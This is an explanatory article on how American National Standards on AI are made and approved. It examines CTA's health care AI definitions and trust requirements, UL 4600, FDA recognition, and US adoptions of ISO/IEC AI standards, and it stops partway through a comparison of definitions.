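# American National Standards on Artificial Intelligence

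## How a document becomes an American National Standard

An American National Standard is a voluntary standard that an accredited US organisation writes and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves under its rules on due process and consensus. ANSI is a private body that represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, through a national committee, in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Most American National Standards have nothing to do with computing. A typical week's new projects concern vending machines, garage doors and gang ripsaws. Since 2020, some standards have dealt with artificial intelligence.

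One of the first of these is ANSI/CTA-2089, a set of definitions for AI. "ANSI" marks the approval, "CTA" stands for the developer, the Consumer Technology Association (a US trade association), and 2089 is the document's number. A full designation also includes a year, and a letter before the year marks a revision. For example, ANSI's weekly bulletin, *Standards Action* (2026), lists CTA's July 2026 proposal to revise ANSI/CTA 2093-2021, on reporting formats for health data, as BSR/CTA 2093-A-202x. "BSR" refers to the Board of Standards Review, the ANSI board that approves standards, and "202x" stands in for a year not yet known. An "R" before the year instead means that the developer reaffirmed the standard without changing its substance. PSMA's *Safety & Compliance Forum*, a trade group's page that reprints such entries, shows "(R2024)" for the reaffirmation of a 2019 standard on portable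 outdoor water heaters.

ANSI writes none of these documents. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* reports more than 210 accredited developers, including trade associations and professional societies. IACET (2026), an organisation that accredits training providers, describes ANSI as sitting "one level up" from these developers. ANSI is also not allowed to interpret a standard, so it must pass any question about what a clause means to the developer.

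ANSI controls procedure through rules set out in its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025). To gain accreditation, an organisation submits its own written procedures to ANSI's Executive Standards Council, which invites public comment and checks them against those rules. Developers are then audited at intervals and must confirm their compliance each year. ANSI's February reminder about this yearly duty stated that the 2025 edition remains in effect unchanged (ANSI, 2026).

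### From project notice to vote

A developer starts by sending ANSI a project notice for publication in *Standards Action*. The notice, known as a PINS after ANSI's Project Initiation Notification System, explains why the standard is needed and lists the groups it is likely to affect and the interest categories that will vote on it. These notices can be very short. CTA's notice for the health data revision lists consumers, manufacturers and retailers as the stakeholders and describes the revision as needed to "reflect current trends and technologies". Interested parties then have 30 days to comment or ask for a discussion, and the developer must answer such requests in writing. If a commenter claims that the proposed standard duplicates or conflicts with another American National Standard, the developer must normally hold a stakeholder meeting before public review, though the outcome does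 not bind the developer.

The developer also forms a consensus body, which votes on the draft. Participation must be open to anyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers. Voting rights must not depend on membership of any organisation, so a company need not join CTA to vote on a CTA standard. Members fall into interest categories, usually based on the business of the employer or sponsor they represent. Every developer must consider at least three categories (producers, users and general interest), and ANSI suggests others, such as consumers, labour, regulatory agencies and testing laboratories.

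Under ANSI's historical criteria for balance, no category may hold more than one third of the seats on a body that deals with a safety-related standard, or a majority on a body that deals with any other standard. On a body of 30 members, each category is therefore limited to 10 seats for a safety-related standard and 15 for any other. If all 30 members vote and approval takes two thirds, a bloc of 15 producers needs five more votes, while a bloc of 10 needs ten more.

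The balance requirement is flexible despite these numerical limits. ANSI states the general principle with "should", which in standards marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. A developer whose consensus body lacks balance must reach out to the missing interests, and the Executive Standards Council can approve a different formula in place of the historical one. The rule against dominance is worded more strictly. No single category, organisation or individual may use superior leverage, strength or representation to exclude fair consideration of other views. But nobody has to test for dominance unless a directly and materially interested party claims in writing that it occurred. Without such a claim, a few well-staffed companies could do most of the drafting unchecked, even in a body that stays within the numerical limits.

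People outside the consensus body can comment during public review, which ANSI announces in *Standards Action*. The minimum period depends on how easily the public can get the text. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), the rules that a laboratory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology follows as an accredited developer, give the three cases:

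- 30 days, if *Standards Action* can print the full text of the revisions
- 45 days, if the public can get an electronic copy within a day of asking
- 60 days in all other cases

A developer may run the public review and the vote at the same time, which shortens the process but means that some members of the consensus body will vote before they have seen the public's objections. The developer must try to resolve each objection that relates to the draft, and must tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If the objection stands, the consensus body receives it with the developer's attempted answer, and members may change their votes. Members also receive any substantive change to the draft and may change their votes in response, and the change must be listed again for public review. ANSI's first example of a substantive change is replacing "shall" with "should", which turns a requirement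 for conformity into advice.

ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement, which is more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. Each developer's procedures must state how it determines consensus. In ANSI's example of acceptable criteria, a majority of the consensus body must vote, counting abstentions, and at least two thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions. If 20 members of a 30-member body vote and 2 of them abstain, the turnout is sufficient because a majority of 30 is 16. Two thirds of the remaining 18 votes is 12, so 12 approvals are enough, although they come from only 40% of the members.

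Some developers have stricter approval rules. NIST's procedures require approval from two thirds of those voting and from a majority of the whole voting list, excluding abstentions and invalid responses. The same ballot would need 15 approvals instead of 12, because the ten members who never replied still count towards the list of 28. NIST also disregards negative votes submitted without reasons when it determines whether a draft has reached consensus.

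A party harmed by a procedural action or failure can appeal, first to the developer and then to ANSI, and has to prove the harm. The right to appeal covers only procedure. For example, a critic can appeal on the ground that the developer never properly considered a technical objection, but the developer may choose whether to hear appeals about whether the objection was correct.

### Approval and maintenance

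After any appeals at the developer's level have ended, the developer sends its evidence to the Board of Standards Review, normally within a year of the close of public comment. If no objections remain, the Board can approve the standard administratively. It can also do this for an ISO or IEC text adopted nationally without changes under an expedited procedure. Remaining objections do not block approval by themselves, but the Board examines whether the developer followed its accredited procedures, reached consensus and tried to resolve the objections.

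Some accredited developers, which ANSI calls audited designators, have the authority to designate their own documents as American National Standards without the Board's approval. They must follow the same due process rules as other developers, and ANSI subjects them to additional audits. A designation such as ANSI/CTA-2089 does not indicate which of the two routes a standard took.

Standards are usually under periodic maintenance, which requires the developer to revise or reaffirm them within five years of approval. The developer can ask for an extension, but approval expires automatically after ten years if the developer has done neither. An AI standard approved in 2020 would have been due for review in 2025 and would lapse in 2030 without action. National adoptions follow separate maintenance rules. Instead of periodic maintenance, a developer can choose continuous maintenance, in which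 anyone may propose a change to any part of the standard at any time and the consensus body acts on proposals according to a published schedule. A third option exempts a standard from the five-year cycle, but only if it covers mature technology, does not concern health or safety, and was approved or last revised at least ten years ago. An AI standard seems unlikely to qualify soon.

ANSI also has a fast track, the provisional standard. The developer must give public notice of the circumstances that warrant it. The ballot can be as short as two weeks. Two thirds of those voting must approve, but the developer need not try to resolve comments or offer an appeal beforehand. The developer must start the full process within 45 days, and the provisional version can last no more than two years.

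### What approval attests

ANSI's approval mainly concerns process. It means that an accredited developer gave notice, let interested parties take part, considered their objections and obtained the necessary votes. ANSI says approval assures users that a standard is "generally acceptable to those that participated" in developing the consensus. This is a modest assurance, and its value depends a good deal on who participated.

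The Board must deny approval to a standard that it finds contrary to the public interest, unfair in its provisions or unsuitable for national use. These grounds go beyond procedure, but none of them is a test of whether the standard works. A developer does not have to show by experiment that companies following a standard on trustworthy AI build more trustworthy systems, or that a set of definitions reduces confusion among the people who use it.

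Approving a standard is separate from assessing whether a product conforms to it, which can be done through testing, inspection, certification or the supplier's own declaration. An American National Standard may describe technical criteria for judging conformity, and it may require an independent assessment for reasons of health, safety or environmental protection, but it cannot name the body that carries out the assessment. A company that advertises an AI product as meeting an ANSI-approved standard may therefore be relying only on its own judgement.

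### Voluntary standards in federal law

ANSI approval does not oblige anyone to follow an American National Standard, but such a standard can acquire legal force because federal agencies must prefer privately developed standards to ones they write themselves. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, in the compilation from GovInfo, requires all federal agencies and departments to use technical standards developed or adopted by voluntary consensus standards bodies, unless doing so would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical. An agency that uses a government-unique standard instead must report its reasons. The text in NIST's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* includes a December 2001 amendment that lifted a ban on paying membership and conference fees for agencies' standards work.

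The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains in Circular A-119 how agencies are to apply the Act. The latest revision on an archived White House list is dated 27 January 2016. Agencies still use the Circular. For example, the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026), a page dated 30 April, provides templates for the department's annual reports under it.

OMB defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. These closely match ANSI's requirements, and OMB wrote its definition of balance to be consistent with ANSI's. A standard developed through ANSI's process is therefore likely to qualify, but the definition depends on how a body works and does not require ANSI's approval. The Circular's concept of a standard includes the definition of terms, so it can cover a document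 like ANSI/CTA-2089. It excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles would not count.

The duty on agencies is weaker than the word "must" suggests. The agency itself judges whether using a standard is "impractical", which includes cases where the standard would be inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient, would not serve the agency's needs, or would be less useful than another standard. The agency also keeps its power to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Before using a standard, it should consider whether the standard is effective, how much it protects public health and safety, and how far knowledge and technology have moved since its last revision. ANSI's approval does not settle most of these questions, and the last may well be the hardest for an older AI standard to meet.

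OMB considers an agency to "use" a standard when it incorporates all or part of it in a regulation, a purchase or other work connected with its mission. A "shall" that applied only to those who chose to conform to the standard can then become an obligation for the regulated company or the supplier, depending on how the agency words the rule or contract. A later edition does not automatically replace the one in a regulation, so a company could be bound by an edition that the developer has already superseded. OMB asks agencies to review such references every three to five years, but an agency may keep the older text, for example if the new one would raise compliance costs without enough benefit.

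## The first AI standards: definitions and trust in health care, 2020 to 2021

CTA published its first two American National Standards on AI in February 2020. ANSI/CTA-2089 defines general AI terms, and ANSI/CTA-2089.1 defines terms for AI in health care. A year later CTA added ANSI/CTA-2090, which lists what developers of health care AI must do for their products to count as trustworthy.

### Why CTA began with vocabulary

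CTA started with definitions because people in health care were using the same words for different things. It announced the two documents as a remedy for this confusion, which it saw particularly in telehealth and remote patient monitoring. JD Supra (2020), a site that carries law firms' articles, cites a complaint by Leonard D'Avolio, a Harvard Medical School professor who also ran the company Cyft. D'Avolio said that if one company calls its work cognitive computing and a competitor says AI, machine learning or data mining, it is hard even to understand what problems they are trying to solve.

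CTA's *About the AI in Health Care Standard* (2020) gives "assistive" and "autonomous" as an example of terms people often confuse. CTA defines assistive intelligence as AI software that "informs" or "drives" diagnosis or clinical management, while the health care provider makes the final decision before anyone takes clinical action. An autonomous system acts on its own. The difference matters to a hospital buying a diagnostic tool because it determines whether a clinician has to check each result.

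The working group on health care began with 30 members and grew to 52 organisations in less than a year. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the insurer Humana, the American Medical Association, the Federation of State Medical Boards and the United Spinal Association. Anandwala (2021), in *CTA Launches New Trustworthiness Standard for AI in Health Care*, puts the membership at 64 organisations by the time of the trust standard. These numbers do not show that the group was balanced in ANSI's sense, because CTA's published lists give neither interest categories nor votes. Most of the listed organisations are companies.

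ANSI/CTA-2089 defines more than 30 terms, including machine learning, model bias, artificial neural network and trustworthiness. It also distinguishes AI and "big data" from machine learning and deep learning. ANSI's *Definitions and Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a later revision. The 11 health care terms in ANSI/CTA-2089.1 include synthetic data, de-identified data, pseudonymised data, software as a medical device and patient decision support system. ANSI's *New American National Standard for AI in Health Care* (2020) adds "artificial intelligence enabled diagnostic system" to the list.

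According to JD Supra, ANSI/CTA-2089.1 also describes problems that are acute in health care. One is data distribution shift, in which a model performs differently because the data it receives in practice differ from the data used to train it. A company in another industry might recalibrate the model, but regulation can make that harder in medicine, where some devices stay in service for decades.

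CTA optimistically predicted that the 11 health care definitions would help care providers make more accurate and consistent decisions. It also acknowledged that the document makes no recommendations for AI products, so a company's correct use of the terms does not show that its product is good.

### What ANSI/CTA-2090 requires

CTA's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), the full text of ANSI/CTA-2090, sets out the "core requirements and baseline" for health care AI to be deemed trustworthy. It divides trust into three kinds. Human trust depends on how people interact with a product and understand it. Technical trust depends on the design and training of the system, especially its data. Regulatory trust comes from laws, regulations and their enforcement.

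Nine statements with "shall" contain the requirements for conformity. The table summarises them beside the main recommendations.

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Human interaction | Make wrong output easy to correct | Make clear what the system can do and how often it errs; mitigate social biases; make the system easy to invoke and dismiss |
| Explanation | Describe the intended prediction, the limits of the training data and the monitoring after release; set performance limits | Describe the type of model; tell stakeholders when and why the model has changed |
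| User interface | Suit the intended audience; tolerate errors; explain the model's logic, accuracy and known limitations | None |
| Autonomy | Document what the system does by itself, what supervision it needs and how to control it | None |
| Bias | List potential uses; choose data that will give fair results; mitigate bias in merged data sets; split data randomly | None |
| Data security | Comply with the relevant law | Assess the risk of a breach and reduce exposure |
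| Privacy | Take steps to keep personal health data private and secure | De-identify data before using them in development |
| Data sources and access | Document where data came from, how the developer processed them and who else can examine them | None |
| Regulation | None | Follow international standards on medical software, risk management and usability |

Some duties appear as both recommendations and requirements. The section on human interaction only recommends that developers help users understand how often a system makes mistakes. But the next section requires developers to tell stakeholders the system's rates of failure and success, and the section on user interfaces requires them to explain accuracy in easy language. The weaker wording therefore makes little difference here. It matters more for dismissing unwanted functions. The manual must explain how to dismiss them, but the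 standard only recommends making this easy, so a product could conform even if the procedure is tedious, as long as the manual explains it clearly.

CTA also recommends, but does not require, mitigating social bias in a system's language and behaviour. Its example is an activity tracker that assumes its user is healthy and can walk 10,000 steps a day. The mandatory bias clauses elsewhere concern the data used to build a system, so they might reduce this kind of problem but do not directly prohibit it.

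The performance clauses leave the most important choices to the developer. The developer must set performance parameters, including failure rates, and limits on how far performance may vary. If a product goes outside those limits, the appropriate stakeholders must be notified. CTA recommends but does not require telling stakeholders the limits in advance. It gives no figures for the parameters or limits and no method for measuring failure.

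The section on regulatory trust contains no "shall" statements. It recommends that makers of AI-based medical devices follow the approaches in IEC 62304 on software lifecycles, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62366 on usability. An informative annex describes the roles of federal agencies, state medical boards and tort law (the law on compensation for harm). The annex also notes that explainable algorithms make it easier to assess liability, which gives developers a reason to avoid transparency.

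### From assistive to autonomous AI

For its scale of autonomy, CTA adapted a 2014 classification by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of medical device regulators. It split the category of software that treats or diagnoses into three levels:

- Assistive AI gives information or recommendations, and the physician makes the final decision.
- Automated AI selects a treatment or diagnosis. In its weaker form the physician has to approve the choice, and in its stronger form the system goes ahead unless the physician overrides it.
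- Autonomous AI treats or diagnoses without any physician intervention required or possible.

The first two levels are hard to tell apart. A system that recommends one drug and a system that selects one drug for approval may look identical to a busy physician, because the physician clicks the same button in both cases. The stronger form of automated AI is easier to distinguish because the treatment goes ahead if the physician does nothing.

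CTA argues that providers need more trust in a product before adopting it when the product is more autonomous or the patient's condition is more severe. Fully autonomous systems are an exception because they need high trust even for conditions that seem minor. CTA's example is low-dose aspirin for a patient who has no symptoms but is at risk of cardiovascular disease. This routine preventive measure can occasionally cause life-threatening bleeding.

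CTA also warns of "overtrust", in which people get into the habit of approving whatever the software recommends. The concern is sensible, because a physician's approval offers little protection if it has become automatic. CTA suggests that if a provider always agrees with a high-risk application, the system could send a reminder of its limitations or the provider could have to retrain. But it says only that such monitoring "may be appropriate". The requirements at the end of the section concern the product's documentation, which must cover the level of autonomy, safe use and how people can control the system.

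### The bias clauses

CTA's discussion of bias includes a Canadian company's test for Alzheimer's that used recordings of speech. The company trained its model only on native English speakers. The model then treated pauses and unfamiliar pronunciations as signs of disease, and wrongly flagged more non-native than native speakers.

Developers usually hold back part of their data to check a model after training. CTA warns that if they divide the data randomly, the validation data has the same bias as the training data. It nevertheless requires developers to select the training, validation and test sets randomly, because this can reduce bias introduced by the split.

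These two statements are compatible only because they concern different biases. If a developer trains a model on the first 80% of a file of patients sorted by age, the model will learn from younger patients and be tested on older ones. Random selection prevents that, but it cannot add patients who were never in the file. In the Alzheimer's case, a random split would have produced a validation set of only native English speakers, and the model could have passed with an excellent score.

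The error can be large. Suppose the developer of a fall detector has recordings of 1,000 falls, 900 by adults under 40 and 100 by people over 75, and randomly holds back 200 for testing. About 180 of these will be falls by younger adults and 20 by older people. If the detector catches 95% of the younger adults' falls and 60% of the older people's, it catches 171 plus 12, or 183 of the 200. The developer can then report a detection rate of 91.5%, although the detector will catch only 60% of falls by customers over 75.

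Reporting results by age group or testing on separately recorded falls among older people would reveal this problem. CTA does not explicitly require either. The developer would, however, have to explain that the training data might restrict the model's use for certain groups, which would at least alert a careful buyer.

Other bias clauses are too vague to test. Developers must "make the right decisions" about the composition of a data set so that the product gives fair results, but CTA does not specify a measure of fairness. When they combine data sets, they must "mitigate or undo" the bias of each one, but CTA does not say how much bias may remain. CTA also assigns all these duties jointly to the model developer, the owner of the product and a domain expert, so it is unclear who is at fault if nobody carries them out.

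### Privacy and data sources

The privacy requirements distinguish between data protected by HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and other data. HIPAA covers health plans, providers, clearinghouses and their business associates. For data outside HIPAA, which includes much of the data from consumer wearables, CTA requires a privacy policy that users can understand and that clearly displays the reasons for collection. People also have a right to know whether a company will use their data to train algorithms, and the company may do so only if they opt in. The wording on de-identification is weaker, stating that organisations "should" remove identifying information before they use data in AI development and should publish their methods.

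The data security clause adds little, since it only requires developers to obey the law that applies to them.

The clauses on data sources are more useful. Developers must document how they acquired the data, what the data set contains, how they merged and processed it, and how they checked its accuracy. They must also disclose whether they added simulated records, how they kept training and test data apart, and whether an independent party has assessed the data. However, CTA does not say who is entitled to see this documentation, so a buyer may need to require access in the contract.

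### What an auditor could check

An outside auditor could check some of CTA's requirements quite easily. One is that errors must be easy to correct. CTA gives the example of a fall detector that reports a fall that did not happen, in which case the care provider can update the record. An auditor testing a wristband that detects falls by older people living alone and alerts a care provider could set off a false alarm and try to correct it. Missed falls are a harder case, because correcting the record later does not help someone who has been lying on the floor for hours.

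The auditor could also read the manual to see whether it explains which functions work automatically and how to dismiss an alert. The three levels of autonomy would help little, because CTA designed them for applications that physicians use to diagnose or treat patients. The sign-up process would show whether customers opt in to having their data used for training. If the company opened its files, the auditor could check whether it had listed potential uses, documented its data and split the recordings randomly.

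The detection rate would be difficult to audit. One company might set a minimum of 95% and another a minimum of 70%. The first would accept up to 50 missed falls in 1,000 and the second up to 300, yet both could meet the performance clause by setting limits, communicating the required information and sending the required notifications. The two percentages might not even be comparable, because one company could test with young volunteers falling onto mats and the other with real falls in care homes.

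An auditor would have to rely largely on judgement to decide whether the interface suits its audience and whether the data produce fair results, so two competent auditors could examine the same wristband and disagree.

### The case for a flexible baseline

It makes sense for CTA to leave out performance figures. A detection rate that is acceptable for a step counter could be disastrous in intensive care, so a single threshold for both would be meaningless. CTA makes a similar point when it says that the US engineering society SAE could define six levels of driving automation because driving is a fairly narrow task, whereas health care AI has many different uses in very different settings. Anandwala reports that Pat Baird of Philips, who co-chaired the working group, said that gaining the trust of different populations requires different approaches. For example, a regulator may want validation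 data, while a patient may want to know in plain words when to ignore the device.

This argument is a better reason for omitting common thresholds than for omitting common measurements. CTA could have required every developer to report results separately for the main groups of intended users, and to say whether the test data came from the same source as the training data. A step counter and an intensive care system could both have met that requirement. Without it, buyers can use the baseline to ask questions but may not be able to compare the answers. Meeting the standard's requirements is not enough to show that a product is trustworthy.

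CTA later moved towards measurement. Haresign (2024), in *Health AI and Standards Solutions*, described a planning council preparing a roadmap for "recognized and measurable" health AI standards, beginning with predictive AI. TWICE's *CTA Launches New Health AI Standard* reports one result, CTA-2135, which concerns whether predictive tools are effective and reliable.

ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, also leaves out performance figures but requires more reasoning from the developer. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published it as an American National Standard on 1 April 2020, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by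 evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The standard lists topics the argument must cover, such as risk analysis, testing and data integrity, but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. The third edition, from March 2023, added examples for trucks, and ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists it as the most recent. A maker of fall detectors taking this approach would have to argue that its tests show the product is safe for older people living alone, and an assessor could challenge weak steps in that argument.

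### Uptake

Recognition by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, would give a health AI standard a practical use. A manufacturer can declare conformity with a recognised standard to meet part of FDA's requirements for reviewing a device before it goes on sale. Anyone may ask FDA to recognise a standard, and FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* explains that the agency may recognise all, part or none of it.

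FDA does not appear to have recognised any of CTA's AI standards. At the start of 2023 it recognised a guidance document from AAMI, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The consulting firm Exponent (2023) and an AAMI adviser quoted by TechNation both described it as the first AI-focused document that FDA had recognised. CTA's health care definitions were almost three years old by then. In December 2025 FDA added another AAMI document, on the cybersecurity of devices that use machine learning. According to AAMI, Baird had also co-chaired the committee that produced it. The changes announced in FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), a notice from August, include no CTA standards. These records do not cover every change FDA has made since 2023, so they do not prove that it never recognised one.

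The lack of recognition may have causes other than the quality of CTA's work. *Unpacking Averages*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, analysed 1,671 entries in FDA's database in September 2024. It found no general growth in recognised software standards and criticised the agency for putting too little effort into digital health and AI. CTA's subject may also be a poor fit for FDA. Morrison Foerster's *CTA Publishes New Standard for Healthcare AI* points out that FDA generally reviews whether products are safe and effective, while much of ANSI/CTA-2090 concerns whether people will trust them.

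There is also little evidence that companies use the standards. CTA's *Definitions/Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* offered both sets of definitions for free, so cost should not have deterred readers. Haresign's slides, hosted on FDA's website, still listed ANSI/CTA-2089.1 and ANSI/CTA-2090 among CTA's AI standards in November 2024. But no manufacturer appears to have publicly declared that a product conforms to ANSI/CTA-2090. By contrast, the self-driving vehicle companies Waymo and Aurora both refer to UL 4600 in their published safety documents, as UL Standards & Engagement notes. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* still built on that standard in 2026.

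## Revised US definitions and adopted ISO/IEC texts, 2021 to 2025

After ANSI/CTA-2090, CTA wrote more AI standards, several for health care. A second accredited developer, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), instead adopted AI standards that ISO and IEC had published. The United States therefore has two approved sets of AI definitions, which overlap and sometimes differ.

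### CTA's later documents

CTA formed its AI committee in February 2019 and wanted both "horizontal" work, which applies across product categories, and "vertical" work on a single category. *Guidelines for Developing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (ANSI/CTA-2096) is horizontal. It describes principles of trustworthy AI and a method for reporting to stakeholders how a particular system follows them. A common reporting method could make products easier to compare than ANSI/CTA-2090 does, but only if companies report the same measurements.

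Not every CTA publication on AI is an American National Standard. According to CTA's *Technology & Standards Procedures Manual*, ANSI approval is a separate step, and the committee must state at the start of a project whether it intends to seek approval.

| Document | Subject | ANSI approval |
|---|---|---|
| CTA-2096 | Principles of trustworthy AI and how to report on them | Yes |
| CTA-2089-A | General AI definitions, revised | Yes |
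| CTA-2089.1 | Health care AI definitions | Yes, reaffirmed in 2025 |
| CTA-2107-A | Managing and safeguarding data for health care AI | Yes |
| CTA-2116 | Types and sources of bias in health care AI, and ways to manage it | Yes |
| CTA-2125 | Telling users about the data and governance behind an AI system | None listed |
| CTA-2114 | Reducing security and privacy risks in machine learning | None listed |
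| CTA-5203 | Overview of security threats to machine learning | No, a white paper |

CTA's white paper *Cybersecurity Threats and Security Controls for ML Based Systems*, or CTA-5203, lists controls that developers should consider when building machine learning systems. Under CTA's manual, white papers are technical information and are exempt from the five-year review required for standards. But Haresign's *Standards Drive Public-Private Partnership Model* includes CTA-5203 in a list headed "Artificial Intelligence Standardization", so a buyer could easily mistake it for a standard.

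Like CTA, the American Dental Association has an approved AI standard for its own field. AI Standards Hub's *ANSI American National Standards Institute*, part of a British catalogue of AI standards, also lists ANSI/ADA 1110-1, which gives guidance on data sets for validating AI that analyses dental images.

### When CTA revised its definitions

Sources give three different dates for the revised definitions, CTA-2089-A. CTA's *AI Definitions* (2019) dates their publication to December 2019. CTA (2023) announced them as recently published in September 2023, and ANSI's store lists them as ANSI/CTA-2089-A-2024.

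The 2019 date almost certainly belongs to the original ANSI/CTA-2089, since CTA announced that edition in February 2020 and a revision is unlikely to have come out before it. CTA probably left the old date on its product page when it replaced the original with the new edition. The other two dates are compatible if CTA published the revision in September 2023 and ANSI approved it in 2024.

Two of Haresign's slide decks from 2024 give some support for this. Both put the ANSI label on CTA-2096 and the health care standards but not on CTA-2089-A, which suggests that ANSI approved CTA-2089-A late in the year. This evidence is weak because the slides may have been out of date. In the second deck, dated 18 November 2024, Haresign described CTA-2125 as under development, although CTA (2025) lists it as published in October.

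Another revision is on the way. In April 2025 CTA (2025) announced a project for ANSI/CTA-2089-B, which will expand the list of defined terms.

CTA began a project to improve its health care definitions in January 2025, but then reaffirmed the existing text as ANSI/CTA-2089.1 R-2025. ANSI's store now marks ANSI/CTA-2089.1-2020 as historical, but only the designation has changed. The definitions still date from February 2020, before the release of ChatGPT.

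### How the United States takes part in SC 42

The international AI standards come from SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology (JTC 1). SC 42's members are national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, so a company cannot join or vote in its own name.

ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) describes two kinds of membership in an ISO committee. Participating members must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, while observers receive documents and may comment. To be a participating member, the United States needs a technical advisory group to work out the US position and an organisation to administer the group. Without such a group, ANSI normally does not vote on draft standards. For SC 42, the advisory group is INCITS's committee on artificial intelligence.

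ANSI's rules open these groups to US companies and organisations, US branches of foreign companies, government bodies, citizens and permanent residents. A company has less direct influence in an advisory group than on a CTA committee, where it votes on the text itself. In the advisory group it helps settle the US position, which other countries may outvote.

### How INCITS adopted ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes through which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. It applies to organisations of any size. PHCPPros' *New Standard Now Available for Purchase via ANSI Webstore* describes its approach as "Plan-Do-Check-Act", meaning that the organisation sets up its processes, runs them, checks the results and makes improvements.

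ANSI holds the US rights to adopt ISO and IEC standards and passes these rights to accredited developers. ANSI's *American National Standards (ANS) Process* (2023), slides from a webinar on national adoption, reports about 2,400 adoptions by about 40 developers.

The first step is to establish who may adopt the text. If an international standard derives from an American developer's own document, that developer has the first right to adopt it. Otherwise the right usually goes to the administrator of the advisory group responsible for the final US position, which for SC 42 is INCITS. The administrator may share the right with another developer or assign it to one. It may also refuse to do either, and nobody can appeal that refusal to ANSI.

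The developer then needs a licence from ANSI to use the text and a project notice that clearly identifies the international standard it intends to adopt. Publishing a notice does not make a developer eligible. The developer must have the licence before it submits the standard for approval, and the international text must be final by then.

The developer must also choose between an identical and a modified adoption. An identical adoption keeps the technical content. It may correct misprints, add advice for users or change terms, such as "lifts" to "elevators", but anything that complies with one version must comply with the other. A modified adoption may add, remove or change requirements if it identifies and explains each difference. If it does not clearly identify the differences, ANSI does not count it as an adoption.

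INCITS chose an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. If it had added a requirement, such as testing AI systems every six months, a company could have met the international standard and failed the American version.

A developer can use an expedited procedure for an identical adoption if its accredited procedures allow it, the US voted or will vote for the international standard, and nobody claims a conflict or duplication with an existing American National Standard. The ballot can be as short as two weeks. The consensus body receives the comments. The developer need not try to resolve them, but it must tell commenters whether the adoption is going ahead. Commenters with unresolved objections can still appeal.

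This is a reasonable shortcut because comments can do little at this stage. A critic of ISO/IEC 42001 could oppose its adoption, but changing a "should" to a "shall" would mean the American and international texts were no longer identical. Anyone who wants different wording has to join the advisory group while SC 42 is still drafting.

INCITS (2024) describes INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024) as an identical national adoption. In the designation, 2023 is the year of the international edition and 2024 is the year of the American one. An Irish reseller's listing of ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023(2024)* (2024) gives a publication date of 29 July 2024 and a length of 64 pages, while ISO (2023) lists the original at 51 pages. An identical adoption may include additional informative material, so the longer document does not necessarily contain extra requirements.

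American companies could use ISO/IEC 42001 before its US adoption. ANSI's *Register for INCITS Workshop Unlocking the Power of AI Management Systems* (2024) advertised a free three-hour session on 7 March about using the standard, more than four months before the American version came out. The adoption gave the text a US designation and a US developer to maintain it, but added no new content.

INCITS may reaffirm its adopted version of a standard when ISO and IEC reaffirm theirs, instead of following the usual American schedule. If ISO and IEC revise or withdraw the standard, INCITS must consider similar action within six months.

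### The other adoptions

INCITS had already adopted at least two other AI standards from SC 42 in 2023, both without technical changes. INCITS/ISO/IEC 22989:2022 (2023) covers concepts and terminology. Schirn (2025) still presented it as the US standard for AI terms in a September 2025 post on ANSI's blog. INCITS/ISO/IEC 23894:2023 (2023) covers risk management, and ANSI's store lists it as the most recent edition.

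INCITS (2023) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own circumstances. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check an organisation against and certify it for meeting. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms that other standards can use.

### Comparing the definitions

CTA charges non-members for its revised definitions, so people without a copy can compare them with ISO/IEC 22989 mainly by the subjects they cover. Both cover machine learning, neural networks and trustworthiness. The opening pages of ISO/IEC 22989 are free to read in BSI's preview of the identical British edition, *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023).

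ISO/IEC 22989 defines artificial intelligence only as a discipline, the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". Under the standard, a product is an "AI system", meaning an engineered system that "generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. A company that says "our AI detects falls" is using "AI" in a sense the standard does not define. CTA's original definitions instead distinguish AI from machine learning, as JD Supra reported.

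The international definition of an AI system is so broad that, read literally, it would include an ordinary spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. A note says that such a system "can use" various AI techniques, but the definition does not require any. This breadth may be deliberate, since techniques change quickly, but it makes the definition a poor test of whether a product should be called AI.

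FDA's glossary of digital health terms uses a third definition, taken from a federal statute. It describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Unlike the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, it does not mention content. A program that writes patient leaflets clearly fits the ISO/IEC definition, but it fits the statutory one only if its text counts as a prediction, recommendation or decision.

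"Trustworthiness" shows a difference in approach. ISO/IEC 22989 discusses it through properties of AI systems:

- robustness, reliability and resilience
- controllability and predictability
- explainability and transparency
- bias and fairness

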